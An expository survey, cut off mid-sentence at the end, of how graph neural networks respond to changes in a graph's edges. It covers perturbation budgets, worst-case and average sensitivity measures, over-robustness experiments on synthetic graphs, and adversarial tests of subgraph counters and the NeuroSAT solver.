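# How sensitive graph neural networks are to changes in the graph: defining the measure, and why the worst case is hard to compute

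## Graph neural networks and the measures of their sensitivity

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each linking two nodes. A molecule is a graph of atoms and bonds, a citation archive is a graph of papers and references, and a payment system is a graph of accounts and transfers. A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as input and computes a representation of each node from the node's own data and its neighbours' data. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) describes GNNs as the default models for data with relational structure, with uses ranging from drug discovery to fraud detection and weather forecasting. Because the edges are part of the input, adding or removing a few of them can change a GNN's output even when each node's own data stay the same. The model's sensitivity is how much small changes of this kind alter its output, and researchers have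 measured it in several ways.

A graph with $n$ nodes has an $n \times n$ adjacency matrix $A$, where $A_{uv} = 1$ if an edge runs from node $u$ to node $v$ and $A_{uv} = 0$ otherwise. Each row of a second matrix $X$ holds one node's features, such as the words in a paper or the element of an atom.

In node classification, the network predicts a class for each node of a single graph. A common test case is Cora, a citation network of 2,708 scientific papers in seven subject classes, with 5,429 citation links and 1,433 word features for each paper. In *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train on the labels of 140 of these papers and test on 1,000 others. In graph classification, the network predicts one class for a whole graph. MUTAG, a standard dataset for this task, contains 188 small molecules in two classes.

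### One layer of message passing

Most GNNs work by message passing. Each layer gathers the current vectors of a node's neighbours, condenses them into one vector, and combines the result with the node's own vector. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, write layer $k$ for a node $v$ as

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_1^{(k)} h_v^{(k-1)} + W_2^{(k)}\, \mathrm{aggr}\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\} + b^{(k)}\right).$$

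Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$ (in a directed graph, the nodes with an edge into $v$), and $h_v^{(0)}$ is the feature vector of $v$. The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the vector $b$ are weights that the network learns in training and shares across all nodes. ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. The last layer usually omits ReLU and outputs one score per class, and the prediction is the class with the highest score. For graph classification, a readout step then pools the final vectors of all nodes into one, for example by adding them.

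The aggregation function "aggr" is a sum, a mean or a maximum, which the layer applies entry by entry. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) worked out in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* how much information about the neighbours each choice preserves. A sum can preserve all the neighbours' values and how often each occurs, if the network first encodes the values suitably. A mean preserves only the proportions of the values, so neighbours with values 1 and 2 give the same result as neighbours with values 1, 1, 2 and 2. A maximum ignores how often each value occurs.

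Sums, means and maximums also respond differently to edge changes. Deleting one neighbour from a sum subtracts that neighbour's value and leaves the other contributions unchanged. Deleting one of $d$ neighbours from a mean also raises the weight of each remaining neighbour from $1/d$ to $1/(d-1)$. Deleting a neighbour from a maximum changes the result only if that neighbour alone had the largest value in some entry.

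A single edge can influence nodes well beyond its two endpoints. Take an undirected edge between $u$ and $v$ and delete it. In layer 1 only $u$ and $v$ lose a message, so only their vectors change. In layer 2 the neighbours of $u$ and $v$ aggregate those changed vectors, and so their own vectors may change too. Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, give the general rule: by layer $\ell$ the effect can have reached every node within $\ell - 1$ steps of either endpoint. If one counts the step across the edge itself, a network with $L$ layers spreads the effect over $L$ steps. (The widely used graph convolutional network, or GCN, goes one step further. It scales each message by the degrees of both nodes, meaning their numbers of edges, so a changed degree at $u$ alters the messages from $u$ to all its neighbours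 already in layer 1.)

By the same rule, the prediction for a node in a $K$-layer network of the kind Liu and colleagues study depends only on nodes within $K$ steps of it. Not every GNN has this limit. In *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019) analyse a model that weights nodes by personalised PageRank, which is how often a random walk that keeps restarting at the target node visits each node. In this model, a few changed edges can shift the predictions for all nodes.

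### What can change, and when

Günnemann's review chapter in *Graph Neural Networks* lists the changes that researchers have studied: adding or removing edges, adding or removing nodes, altering node features, and altering training labels. Adding nodes is called node injection. It models an attacker who cannot edit other people's accounts but can open new ones, and *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks Subject to Node* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the attacks that have proven effective. Deleting a node has the same effect on the remaining nodes as deleting all its edges, so for node classification an analysis of edge deletions also covers node deletion. An attacker can also leave the target node and its features unchanged and alter something else in its neighbourhood, which Günnemann calls an indirect attack.

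The mathematics is the same whether the errors in a graph come from an attack or are accidental. Günnemann gives the example of gene interaction networks, which often contain spurious edges because of the way biologists construct them.

When a change is made matters more to the analysis than why it is made. A prediction-time change ("evasion") alters the graph after training, while the network's weights stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues give the example of bot accounts that add or drop connections in a social network to mislead a fake-news detector already in use. A training-time change ("poisoning") alters the data from which the network learns, and so alters the weights too. Finding the worst such change requires solving one optimisation problem inside another, because each candidate graph leads to a different trained network. Günnemann points out that poisoning is the more natural scenario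 when one graph serves for both training and prediction, as Cora does. The definitions below nevertheless take the weights as fixed, so that any difference in the output comes from the changed graph alone.

### The perturbation set

A statement about sensitivity means little until the analyst says which changes count. The perturbation set is the collection of all changed graphs that the analyst allows, given the original. Bojchevski and Günnemann defined it by means of fragile edges, and later work has largely kept their scheme. A fragile edge is a node pair whose edge may be added or removed; every other pair keeps its original state. Write $E$ for the original edge set, $F$ for the set of fragile edges and $E'$ for the edge set after the change. Then the perturbation set $Q$ contains every graph that satisfies three conditions:

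$$E \setminus F \;\subseteq\; E' \;\subseteq\; E \cup F,$$

$$|E \setminus E'| + |E' \setminus E| \;\le\; \Delta,$$

$$|N(v) \setminus N'(v)| + |N'(v) \setminus N(v)| \;\le\; \delta_v \quad \text{for every node } v.$$

The top line confines all changes to fragile edges. The middle line limits the total number of deletions and additions in the whole graph to the global budget $\Delta$. The bottom line limits the number of changes at each node $v$ to a local budget $\delta_v$, where $N'(v)$ denotes the neighbours of $v$ after the change. The original graph always belongs to $Q$.

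The choice of $F$ determines which edges can change. If $F = E$, only deletions are possible, but if $F$ contains all pairs of distinct nodes, any edge may be added or deleted. Bojchevski and Günnemann also allow an interpretation without an attacker, in which the fragile edges are those whose presence the analyst is uncertain about.

Papers differ in small ways that affect how their numbers compare. In a directed graph, Bojchevski and Günnemann count a changed edge against the local budget of the node where it starts, whereas Liu and colleagues count it against the budget of the node where it ends. In an undirected graph, changing one edge alters two entries of the adjacency matrix and counts against the local budgets of both nodes. Liu and colleagues also extend the set of allowed changes to features, letting each feature of each node vary within a given interval.

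Günnemann gives a mostly practical reason for counting changed edges instead of using a subtler notion of similarity between graphs. Some graph distances are intractable to compute, including the general edit distance, which is the smallest number of edits that turn one graph into another when the correspondence between their nodes isn't given. Checking a budget only requires counting the entries in which two matrices differ. A budget limits the size of a change, but it doesn't establish whether the changed graph still deserves the original label.

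### Five ways to measure sensitivity

The largest output change is the most direct measure. With $f(G)$ for the network's output on graph $G$, it is

$$\max_{G' \in Q} \; \lVert f(G') - f(G) \rVert.$$

This measure needs no classes or labels, so it also applies to networks that output a quantity or an intermediate representation. Some of the literature uses "worst case" to mean the worst features for a given change to the graph, rather than the worst change for given features. The measure that Zhang and colleagues criticise as too pessimistic is of this kind, since it fixes the changed graph and takes the maximum over all feature vectors of length one.

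For a classifier, the direction of the change matters as well as its size. The margin is the score of the class under test minus the score of a competing class, and the prediction flips when it falls below zero. Bojchevski and Günnemann define the worst-case margin as the smallest value that any graph in the perturbation set produces. For a target node $t$, class $y$ and competitor $c$,

$$m^*_{y,c}(t) = \min_{G' \in Q} \left( s_y(t, G') - s_c(t, G') \right),$$

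where $s_y(t, G')$ is the score of class $y$ for node $t$ on the changed graph. If this is positive for every competitor $c$, no allowed change can flip the prediction. The class $y$ may be the predicted one or the true one, and the choice matters: a node that the network misclassifies from the start has a negative margin to its true class before anyone changes an edge. (A margin of exactly zero is a tie, which Liu and colleagues treat as a failure and Lu and colleagues as a pass.)

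The robustness radius measures how large a change to the graph a prediction can withstand. Lu and colleagues define it as the largest global budget at which no allowed change flips the prediction, with no local budgets in force. It is measured in edges, which makes it easier to compare across models than a margin is. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten makes every margin and every output change ten times larger, but the predictions and the radius stay the same. But the radius is a whole number, and often a small one, so it cannot distinguish a node whose prediction barely survives one deletion from a node whose prediction survives it comfortably.

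The share of nodes whose predictions flip can be measured in two ways. An analyst may look for a separate changed graph to flip each node and count the nodes for which one exists, or look for a single changed graph that flips as many nodes as possible at once. Günnemann stresses this difference. The single-graph share can never be larger than the other, because every node that flips in the shared graph also counts when each node can have its own. Neither share is the same as lost accuracy, because a flip can turn a wrong prediction into a right one. When Zhang and colleagues changed edges at random in the MUTAG test molecules, the mean accuracy of their GCNs rose from 70.0 to 73.2 per cent.

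Average-case sensitivity replaces the maximum with an expected value, and here one has to ask what is random. Zhang and colleagues fix both the original and the changed graph and draw the features from a probability distribution. Their measure is the expected squared change in output,

$$\mathbb{E}_X \, \lVert f(G', X) - f(G, X) \rVert^2.$$

Abbahaddou and colleagues measure sensitivity as the probability, under the distribution of the data, that a change within a given distance moves the output by more than a chosen threshold. *Graph Convolutional Neural Networks Sensitivity under Probabilistic Error Model* (2022) places the randomness in the edges instead, so it concerns typical errors in the graph rather than typical data.

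The average over a set of cases never exceeds the maximum over the same cases, as *Lipschitz Continuous Algorithms for Graph Problems* (2022) also notes for classical graph algorithms, but it can be much smaller. For example, when a network only adds up the neighbours' values, with one number per node, adding or deleting a single undirected edge produces a squared change in output of 1 for the worst feature vector of length one. For a vector drawn uniformly from all vectors of length one, a formula of Zhang and colleagues gives an average squared change of $2/n$, or 0.02 in a graph of 100 nodes. Even when the average is low, a few inputs can therefore produce a squared change fifty times as large.

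### Three neighbours, and two answers

These measures can give different results even on a very small graph. Suppose a node averages the values of its three neighbours, 3, 1 and −2, and is classified as positive if the mean exceeds 0. The mean is 2/3, so the prediction is positive. The only change allowed to the graph is the deletion of one edge.

| Edge deleted | New mean | Size of change | Prediction |
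|---|---|---|---|
| to the neighbour with value 3 | −1/2 | 7/6 | flips to negative |
| to the neighbour with value 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | stays positive |
| to the neighbour with value −2 | 2 | 4/3 | stays positive |

Deleting the edge to −2 changes the output most, but deleting the edge to 3 gives the worst-case margin, because it lowers the mean (which serves as the margin here) to −1/2. Deleting a value $x$ from a mean $\mu$ of $d$ neighbours moves the mean by $(\mu - x)/(d-1)$, so the output changes most when the deleted value is furthest from the mean in either direction. The prediction can flip only if the mean moves towards the threshold of zero, and deleting −2 moves it away, which makes the positive prediction more secure.

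The robustness radius is 0 because one deletion is enough to flip the class. If the deleted edge is chosen at random, each with probability 1/3, the expected size of the change is 8/9 and the probability of a flip is 1/3. The size must be absolute or squared because the three new means average 2/3, the original value, so the signed changes cancel and would suggest that the node is perfectly stable.

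The aggregation function matters as much as the choice of measure. If the node sums its neighbours' values, the output is 2. Deleting the edge to the neighbour with value 3 changes the output the most, from 2 to −1, and is the only deletion that flips the class, so that edge is the worst case under both measures. If the node takes the maximum instead, the output is 3, no single deletion flips the class, and the radius under deletions rises to 1.

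Real data occasionally show the same kind of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues compared random edge changes with a search for the edges that change the output most on average. On MUTAG and on ENZYMES, a set of 600 protein graphs, they allowed each method up to 5 per cent of the $n^2$ possible modifications to a graph; on Cora each method changed 1,000 edges. In eight of nine combinations of dataset and architecture, the search produced both the larger output change and the larger loss of accuracy. The exception was a sum-aggregating network on MUTAG. The search changed its output by 96.3 on average and the random changes by only 28.6, but accuracy fell from 82.9 to 76.6 per cent under the search and to 70.5 per cent under the random changes. The accuracies varied by several points across the ten trained models, so it is uncertain which method reduced accuracy more. However, the search clearly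 did not cause anywhere near three times the loss of accuracy, even though it changed the output more than three times as much.

### How fast the perturbation set grows

The largest output change, the worst-case margin and the radius all depend on the most extreme graph in the perturbation set, and the obvious way to find it is to try every graph. An undirected graph with $n$ nodes has $N = n(n-1)/2$ node pairs. Flipping a pair means deleting its edge if there is one and adding an edge if there is not. The number of ways to flip exactly $k$ pairs is

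$$\binom{N}{k} = \frac{N(N-1)\cdots(N-k+1)}{k!},$$

which for fixed $k$ grows roughly in proportion to $n^{2k}$. (Zhang and colleagues put the cost of a brute-force search over $m$ changes at $n^m$. That is too low, because each change involves a choice of two nodes.) Cora, with its links taken as undirected, has 3,665,278 pairs.

| Number of flips $k$ | Any node pair in Cora | Deletions only |
|---|---|---|
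| 1 | 3.7 × 10⁶ | 5,429 |
| 2 | 6.7 × 10¹² | 1.5 × 10⁷ |
| 3 | 8.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2.7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 5 | 5.5 × 10³⁰ | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10⁵⁹ | 6.1 × 10³⁰ |

A computer that evaluated a million graphs per second would need about eleven weeks to check all pairs of flips and about 260,000 years to check all triples. With a global budget of $\Delta$, the search has to cover every $k$ from 0 to $\Delta$.

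The limited reach of message passing reduces the number of deletions to check when looking for the worst case. In a two-layer network, only edges near the target node affect its output, and a paper in Cora has about four links on average. The limited reach rules out far fewer additions, since a new edge can bring any of the other 2,700 or so papers into the target's neighbourhood.

A search over a huge number of candidates can still be easy. If a node only averages its neighbours' values, deleting the $k$ largest lowers the mean most, and sorting finds them without trying combinations. Similarly, Bojchevski and Günnemann compute exact worst-case margins for their PageRank model in polynomial time when only local budgets apply, even though $F$ alone allows up to $2^{|F|}$ graphs. Adding a global budget makes the general problem NP-hard.

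## Which changes to a graph are realistic: definitions and experiments with known labels

A budget on changes works fairly well for images because a person can see that an altered picture still shows a stop sign. This kind of check is impossible for a graph of several thousand papers, where nobody can tell by looking whether a paper still belongs to its class. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, argue that counting changed edges is a poor substitute, since most nodes in real graphs have few neighbours.

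An average paper in Cora has about four links, of which 3.2 lead to papers of its own class. Under a local budget of four changes, it can therefore lose all its neighbours, or gain more neighbours from another class than it has from its own. Global budgets can be even looser. In the version of Cora that Gosch and colleagues use, a global budget of five per cent of the 5,278 edges is 263 changes, all of which can affect the same node unless there is also a local budget.

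Nodes with few neighbours also tend to be the easiest to attack. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, derive this for a one-layer GCN under strong simplifications: each node's features identify its class, most neighbours share that class, and every added edge is equally harmful. A new neighbour then makes up a larger share of what a node aggregates when the node has few neighbours. So a few edge changes can replace the whole neighbourhood of the nodes whose predictions flip most easily, and for some of these nodes the new prediction may be correct.

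### Constraints beyond the edge count

One remedy is to require that the changed graph keep some statistical property of the original. Günnemann explains that real networks have characteristic degree distributions, clustering and diameters, so a different prediction is unsurprising if two graphs differ visibly in these respects. The attack Nettack, which Zügner and colleagues introduced in 2018, allows only changed graphs whose degrees follow a power law similar to the original's.

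A simple counterexample shows that this does not protect the labels. Take an edge between two physics papers, $i$ and $j$, and an edge between two biology papers, $u$ and $v$. Replace them with the edges $i$–$v$ and $u$–$j$. All four papers have as many links as before, so the degree distribution is exactly the same, but two links within a field have become two links between fields. Repeating the swap turns a graph in which papers mostly cite their own field into one in which they mostly cite the other. If one picks the pairs at random and continues for long enough, nothing remains of the original wiring except the degrees. (The power-law test has a narrower problem too, in that not every real network has a power-law degree distribution to preserve.)

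Li and colleagues proposed in 2021 to report how much an attack changes degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes to link to nodes of similar degree. This measure fails in the same way. If $i$ has the same degree as $u$, and $j$ the same degree as $v$, the swap leaves assortativity unchanged. Even effective attacks on Cora and on Pubmed, another citation network, mostly changed it by less than 1 per cent.

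Homophily, the tendency of nodes to link to similar nodes, is closer to what matters. For injected nodes, Chen and colleagues proposed in 2022 a measure that Gosch and colleagues restate as

$$h_u = \mathrm{sim}(r_u, x_u), \qquad r_u = \sum_{j \in N(u)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}\, x_j,$$

where $x_u$ is the feature vector of node $u$, $d_u$ is its degree and sim is the cosine similarity. The measure compares a node with a weighted sum of its neighbours. Chen and colleagues found that injection attacks give the distribution of $h_u$ a long tail that the clean graph lacks, and that an attacker can avoid the tail by keeping each change in $h_u$ below a threshold. A limit on homophily therefore does rule out some conspicuous injections.

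The limit constrains edge changes much less, because attacks that only rewire existing nodes barely change the distribution. An attacker can also get around the limit because the measure compares features, and in a large graph some nodes of the other class will have features much like the target's. Linking the target to those nodes changes the class composition of its neighbourhood while $h_u$ stays nearly constant. Gosch and colleagues argue this informally but do not prove it.

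A different approach uses domain knowledge to identify fragile edges like those in the previous section. A biologist could list the gene interactions with weak experimental support and hold all others fixed. A random-error model goes further and gives each doubtful edge a probability. The list settles which changes are plausible, which may be enough for an analyst who worries about measurement error. Every graph in the perturbation set could be the true graph, so a prediction that varies across the set is unreliable whatever the correct label is. However, the list does not establish that the label stays the same, because changing a doubtful edge may change a label that depends on it.

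### A graph model with a known best answer

Gosch and colleagues generated graphs from a contextual stochastic block model to find out how often ordinary budgets change the correct label. Each node is assigned to one of two classes with equal probability. Its features come from a normal distribution centred on $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each feature. Two nodes of the same class link with probability $p$, and two nodes of different classes link with a smaller probability $q$. The distance between the two centres is $K\sigma$, so a larger $K$ makes the classes easier to tell apart by their features.

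The graphs had 1,000 nodes and 21 features. With $p = 0.63$ per cent and $q = 0.15$ per cent, an average node has 3.2 neighbours of its own class and 0.7 of the other, as in Cora. The team drew ten graphs for each of eight values of $K$. It added a new node to each graph 1,000 times and classified that node each time, with the labels of all the other nodes available.

Because the rules that generate the data are known, so is the best possible classifier. It is the Bayes classifier, which picks whichever class is more probable given the graph, the features and the known labels. For a new node $v$ with $n_1$ neighbours in class 1 and $n_0$ in class 0, its log-odds work out as

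$$\log \frac{P(y_v = 1)}{P(y_v = 0)} \approx \frac{2\mu^{\top} x_v}{\sigma^2} + (n_1 - n_0)\,\log\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)},$$

apart from a small term that vanishes when the classes are equal in size. The second logarithm is about 1.44, so each neighbour multiplies the odds of its own class by about 4.2. If the features reveal nothing, a node with three neighbours in its own class and one in the other has odds of about 18 to 1. Adding two neighbours from the other class makes the odds even, and adding a third reverses them. Deleting an edge to a node of its own class has exactly the same effect as adding one to the other class, and Gosch and colleagues prove that no sequence of edits changes the Bayes classifier's answer faster than these do.

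The features contribute $K^2/2$ to the log-odds of the right class on average. This equals the contribution of about a third of an edge at $K = 1$, about three edges at $K = 3$ and nearly nine at $K = 5$.

Gosch and colleagues compare the network under test, $f$, with a reference classifier, $g$, which is the Bayes classifier. A changed graph $G'$ in the perturbation set is adversarial for $f$ at a node if it meets the three conditions in the middle column below, and over-robust if it meets the three in the right column.

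| | Adversarial graph | Over-robust graph |
|---|---|---|
| Network on the original graph | $f(G) = g(G)$ | $f(G) = g(G)$ |
| Reference after the change | $g(G') = g(G)$ | $g(G') \neq g(G)$ |
| Network after the change | $f(G') \neq g(G)$ | $f(G') = g(G)$ |

A classifier is over-robust when its prediction stays the same even though a change to the graph has altered the correct label. The usual definition of robustness counts this as a success. For example, a classifier that gives every node the same class has no adversarial graphs, because its output never changes. It is still over-robust wherever a change to the graph alters the reference label of a node that it had classified correctly.

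### How often ordinary budgets change the label

The budgets ranged from one edge to the target node's degree plus 2, similar to those in Zügner and colleagues' work. For each budget, Gosch and colleagues connected the target to that many nodes of the other class, choosing those with the most similar features. The lower six rows of this table give the percentage of target nodes for which this changed the Bayes classifier's answer.

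| | K = 0.1 | K = 0.5 | K = 1.0 | K = 2.0 | K = 3.0 | K = 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy, features only (%) | 50.8 | 59.0 | 68.4 | 83.4 | 92.6 | 99.3 |
| Best accuracy, features and graph (%) | 89.7 | 90.3 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 97.4 | 99.8 |
| Budget of 1 edge | 14.3 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Budget of 2 edges | 35.9 | 31.2 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Budget of 3 edges | 58.5 | 53.8 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
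| Budget of 4 edges | 76.5 | 73.0 | 66.6 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
| Budget equal to degree | 75.7 | 60.0 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Budget of degree plus 2 | 100 | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

The size of the budget nearly guarantees the 99.4 per cent entry at $K = 1.0$. With a budget of degree plus 2, the added neighbours outnumber the original neighbours from the node's own class by at least two, and at $K = 1.0$ the features can seldom make up for that. The smaller budgets are more informative. At $K = 1.0$, a single added edge changes the correct answer for one node in eleven, and three edges change it for nearly half. A network that passed every test at a budget of three would therefore be wrong on nearly half of these changed graphs.

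The percentages fall towards zero as the features become more informative. At $K = 5.0$, a classifier can almost ignore the edges, and four changes alter the correct label for only 3.4 per cent of nodes. The number of edge changes that counts as "small" therefore varies with how much the labels depend on the edges, which nobody has measured for most real datasets.

### How much measured robustness is over-robustness

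Gosch and colleagues trained six GNN architectures on such graphs. For each node, they counted how many changes the prediction withstood and divided that number by the node's degree. They then computed the share of this robustness that lay beyond the point where the correct label changed. If a prediction withstands four changes but the correct label switches after the second, half of its robustness is over-robustness.

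The result depends heavily on the attack used to choose the changes. The table gives the share at $K = 0.5$, with a budget equal to the node's degree. "Similar features" is the method described above. Nettack picks edges that harm a simplified stand-in for the network, and GR-BCD picks them using the network's own gradients.

| Share of robustness that is over-robustness (%) | Similar features | Nettack | GR-BCD |
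|---|---|---|---|
| Network that ignores edges | 35.6 | 26.4 | – |
| GCN | 30.3 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| GAT (weights neighbours by attention) | 29.2 | 15.1 | 9.2 |
| GCN with label propagation | 20.9 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| GAT with label propagation | 20.5 | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| Label propagation alone | 13.7 | 5.4 | – |

A network that ignores edges never changes its prediction when edges change, so its over-robustness is an upper limit for attacks that choose edges without regard to the network under test. The GCN comes close to that limit against the similar-features attack, but its figure is only a quarter as large against GR-BCD, the strongest attack here. All six architectures showed some over-robustness, but the 30 per cent figure depends on both the GCN and the use of a weak attack. A weak attack often adds enough edges to change the label before it flips the prediction, and any further changes that leave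 the prediction the same count as over-robustness.

The choice of attack can also reverse a comparison between models. When the attack links the target to random nodes of the other class, label propagation is by far the least robust method under the usual measure. After correction for changed labels, label propagation is the most robust for $K$ up to 0.5. With strong attacks the two rankings largely agree, which is reassuring for work on real graphs, where the correction isn't available.

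Label propagation is an older and simpler method than a GNN. It starts from the known labels and repeatedly blends each node's current scores with those of its neighbours:

$$F^{(t)} = \alpha\, D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2} F^{(t-1)} + (1-\alpha)\, Y.$$

Row $i$ of $F$ holds the class scores of node $i$, $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees, $Y$ holds the known labels and $\alpha$ sets the blending strength. To combine the method with a GNN, one uses the GNN's predictions as the rows of $Y$ for unlabelled nodes. At $K = 0.5$ this raised the GCN's accuracy from 71.5 to 86.1 per cent, close to the best possible 90.3, and lowered its over-robustness under every attack in the table. Gosch and colleagues report no loss of accuracy from the combination, which holds where the graph matters most, but at $K = 5.0$ the GCN's accuracy fell from 96.0 to 94.7 per cent.

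The improvement likely occurs because the Bayes classifier uses the neighbours' labels, while an ordinary GNN has only their features. When features are nearly uninformative, a GNN can barely distinguish a new neighbour of the wrong class from one of the right class, so its output hardly changes. Part of the over-robustness is therefore due to missing information rather than a flaw in how the network processes the information it has.

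The same measure can also be used to test the degree constraint. Gosch and colleagues ran Nettack with and without its power-law check on a second family of synthetic graphs, whose degrees do follow a power law. The check made almost no difference to over-robustness at any budget from one edge to degree plus 2, as expected from the edge-swap argument.

They also prove that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. If the available set of classifiers includes a Bayes classifier, and the reference is itself one, then any classifier that minimises ordinary error plus a penalty for adversarial and over-robust graphs is also a Bayes classifier. This existence result leaves open whether a GNN can represent such a classifier and whether training would find it. Minimising the penalty alone is not enough, because both definitions apply only to nodes that the classifier got right before the change.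 A classifier that always gives the opposite of the Bayes answer therefore incurs no penalty.

### Graphs without a reference classifier

Nobody knows the probabilities that generated Cora's links, so Gosch and colleagues had no Bayes classifier to compare against and could only count how many added links a prediction withstands. On Cora-ML, a related dataset, they linked each target paper to more and more papers of one other class. For papers that started with a single link, the median prediction stayed the same after more than ten additions. Label propagation was slightly less accurate than the GCN (84.0 per cent against 87.1), and its predictions changed after fewer than half as many additions.

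They conjecture that the most stable of these predictions are over-robust. This is plausible, because a paper with one old link and ten new ones into another field looks like a paper from the other field. But the words in a paper may identify its topic so well that ten links shouldn't outweigh them, as at the higher values of $K$ in the block model. Without a reference classifier, the data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

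Even where a reference exists, what it measures is open to dispute. In the block model, labels are assigned first and edges are generated from them, so editing an edge cannot change a label. It changes which label is more probable given the graph, assuming the edges arose naturally. A fraudster who buys links to honest accounts is still a fraudster, and a detector that still classifies them as one is right, whatever label the Bayes classifier would now assign. But if someone takes over an honest account and uses it to contact other fraudsters, the new edges are real evidence, and a detector that ignores them fails. Gosch and colleagues have this second case in mind when they describe label propagation as a defence. Which case applies depends on how the change came about, which cannot be determined from the changed graph alone.

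### Counting subgraphs

The dispute disappears when the correct answer is a mathematical fact about the graph. In *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Campi, Gosch and colleagues (2023) trained networks to count small patterns: triangles, cycles of four nodes, and chordal cycles, which are four-node cycles with one diagonal. The networks had to count induced copies, meaning sets of nodes whose edges form exactly the pattern. Ordinary message passing cannot count induced copies of patterns with three or more nodes, so the researchers tested two stronger architectures. In theory, PPGN can count any pattern of three nodes and I²-GNN any pattern of four.

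An exact algorithm gives the correct count after each edit without processing the whole graph again. Changing the edge between $i$ and $j$ affects only copies that contain both nodes. If no two nodes of the pattern are more than $d$ steps apart, all those copies lie within $d$ steps of $i$. The algorithm only needs to count the pattern in that neighbourhood before and after the edit and add the difference to the old total.

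Campi and colleagues used three perturbation sets. The first allows any edge changes within the budget. The second allows only those that keep the number of copies of the pattern the same, and the third only those that preserve every existing copy and create no new one. In the first set, a network can go wrong either by failing to follow a change in the count or by reacting to edge changes that don't affect it. In the other two sets the correct count stays the same, so every new error is of the second kind.

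The dataset contained 5,000 random graphs, each with 30 nodes in three communities. For each of five training runs, the team attacked 100 test graphs for which the network had predicted the correct count, with budgets of 1, 5, 10 and 25 per cent of the average number of edges. If the communities are equal in size, the average graph has about 70 edges, so the largest budget is about 18. An attack succeeded if the prediction, rounded to the nearest integer, became wrong and the error at least doubled. The table summarises success across all budgets on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means every attack succeeded even at the smallest budget.

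| Network and perturbation set | Triangle | 4-cycle | Chordal cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN, any change | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| PPGN, same count | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| PPGN, same copies | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| I²-GNN, any change | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| I²-GNN, same count | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| I²-GNN, same copies | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.38 |

PPGN's failures on four-node patterns don't contradict the theory, which guarantees only that it can count three-node patterns. I²-GNN's failures are more informative because it can in principle count four-node patterns exactly, yet changes that left every copy in place often made its count wrong. Triangle counts were much harder to break. When the number of triangles had to stay the same, the search found no successful attack on I²-GNN.

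Requiring that the answer stay the same can leave few or no edits to test, and a failed search then means little. Of the 435 node pairs in such a graph, an average of 205 can change without affecting any triangle. For paths of three nodes the average is 0.02, so in almost every graph any single edit creates or destroys a path. Campi and colleagues attribute the few exceptions to their overall result to these nearly empty sets of allowed edits.

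The networks also failed on graphs that no attacker had changed. Campi and colleagues trained PPGN on 10-node graphs in which each possible edge was present with probability 0.3, and tested it on graphs in which that probability was 0.8. Its average error in counting triangles rose from 0.006 to 2.98, whereas a PPGN trained on the denser graphs had an error of 0.009. So the attacks probably exposed a general failure to learn counting, not just errors on a few unusual inputs.

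### Satisfiability and shortest tours

For harder problems, solving each changed instance from scratch takes too much computation. *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Geisler, Sommer and colleagues, 2021) instead uses changes whose effect on the answer can be proved. Its first problem is satisfiability, which means deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, and it is true when every clause contains at least one true literal (a variable or its negation). NeuroSAT, a GNN for this problem, represents the formula as a graph with an edge between each clause and every literal in it.

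The assignment a = true and c = true satisfies the clauses "a or b" and "not a or c". It still satisfies them if other literals are added or deleted, as long as a stays in the first clause and c in the second. Deleting literals from the clauses of an unsatisfiable formula, or adding whole clauses, only makes the formula stricter, so it stays unsatisfiable. In effect, these rules use logic to define a set of fragile edges, which guarantees that changing those edges preserves the label.

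NeuroSAT was correct on 89.1 per cent of test formulas with 10 to 40 variables. When Geisler and colleagues changed up to 5 per cent of the literals, or added 25 per cent more clauses to some unsatisfiable formulas, its accuracy fell to 50.0 per cent. Random changes within the same limits reduced it to 86.4 per cent. For formulas with 50 to 100 variables, the three figures were 81.1, 39.4 and 78.6 per cent.

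NeuroSAT did worst on satisfiable formulas, where accuracy fell below 20 per cent. Changing 0.2 per cent of the literals made it misclassify more than half of them. It did better on unsatisfiable formulas, but deleting literals still caused errors in 30 per cent of cases, and on the larger formulas the attacks could push accuracy to just under 50 per cent. NeuroSAT's developers suspect that it answers "satisfiable" only after it has found a solution. If so, an attack on a satisfiable formula only has to make the solution harder to find, and the changed formula may well be a harder problem with the same answer. That would not account for the errors on unsatisfiable formulas, which have no solution to find. Geisler and colleagues reply that the difficulty is specific to the model and that a general solver ought to cope with any valid instance. In their view, the budget measures only how far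 the test has moved from the training data, not whether a change is noticeable.

Their other case is the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of points. Here the answer changes, but in a known way. Suppose that $P$ and $Q$ are neighbours on the shortest tour and that a new point $Z$ lies where the detour

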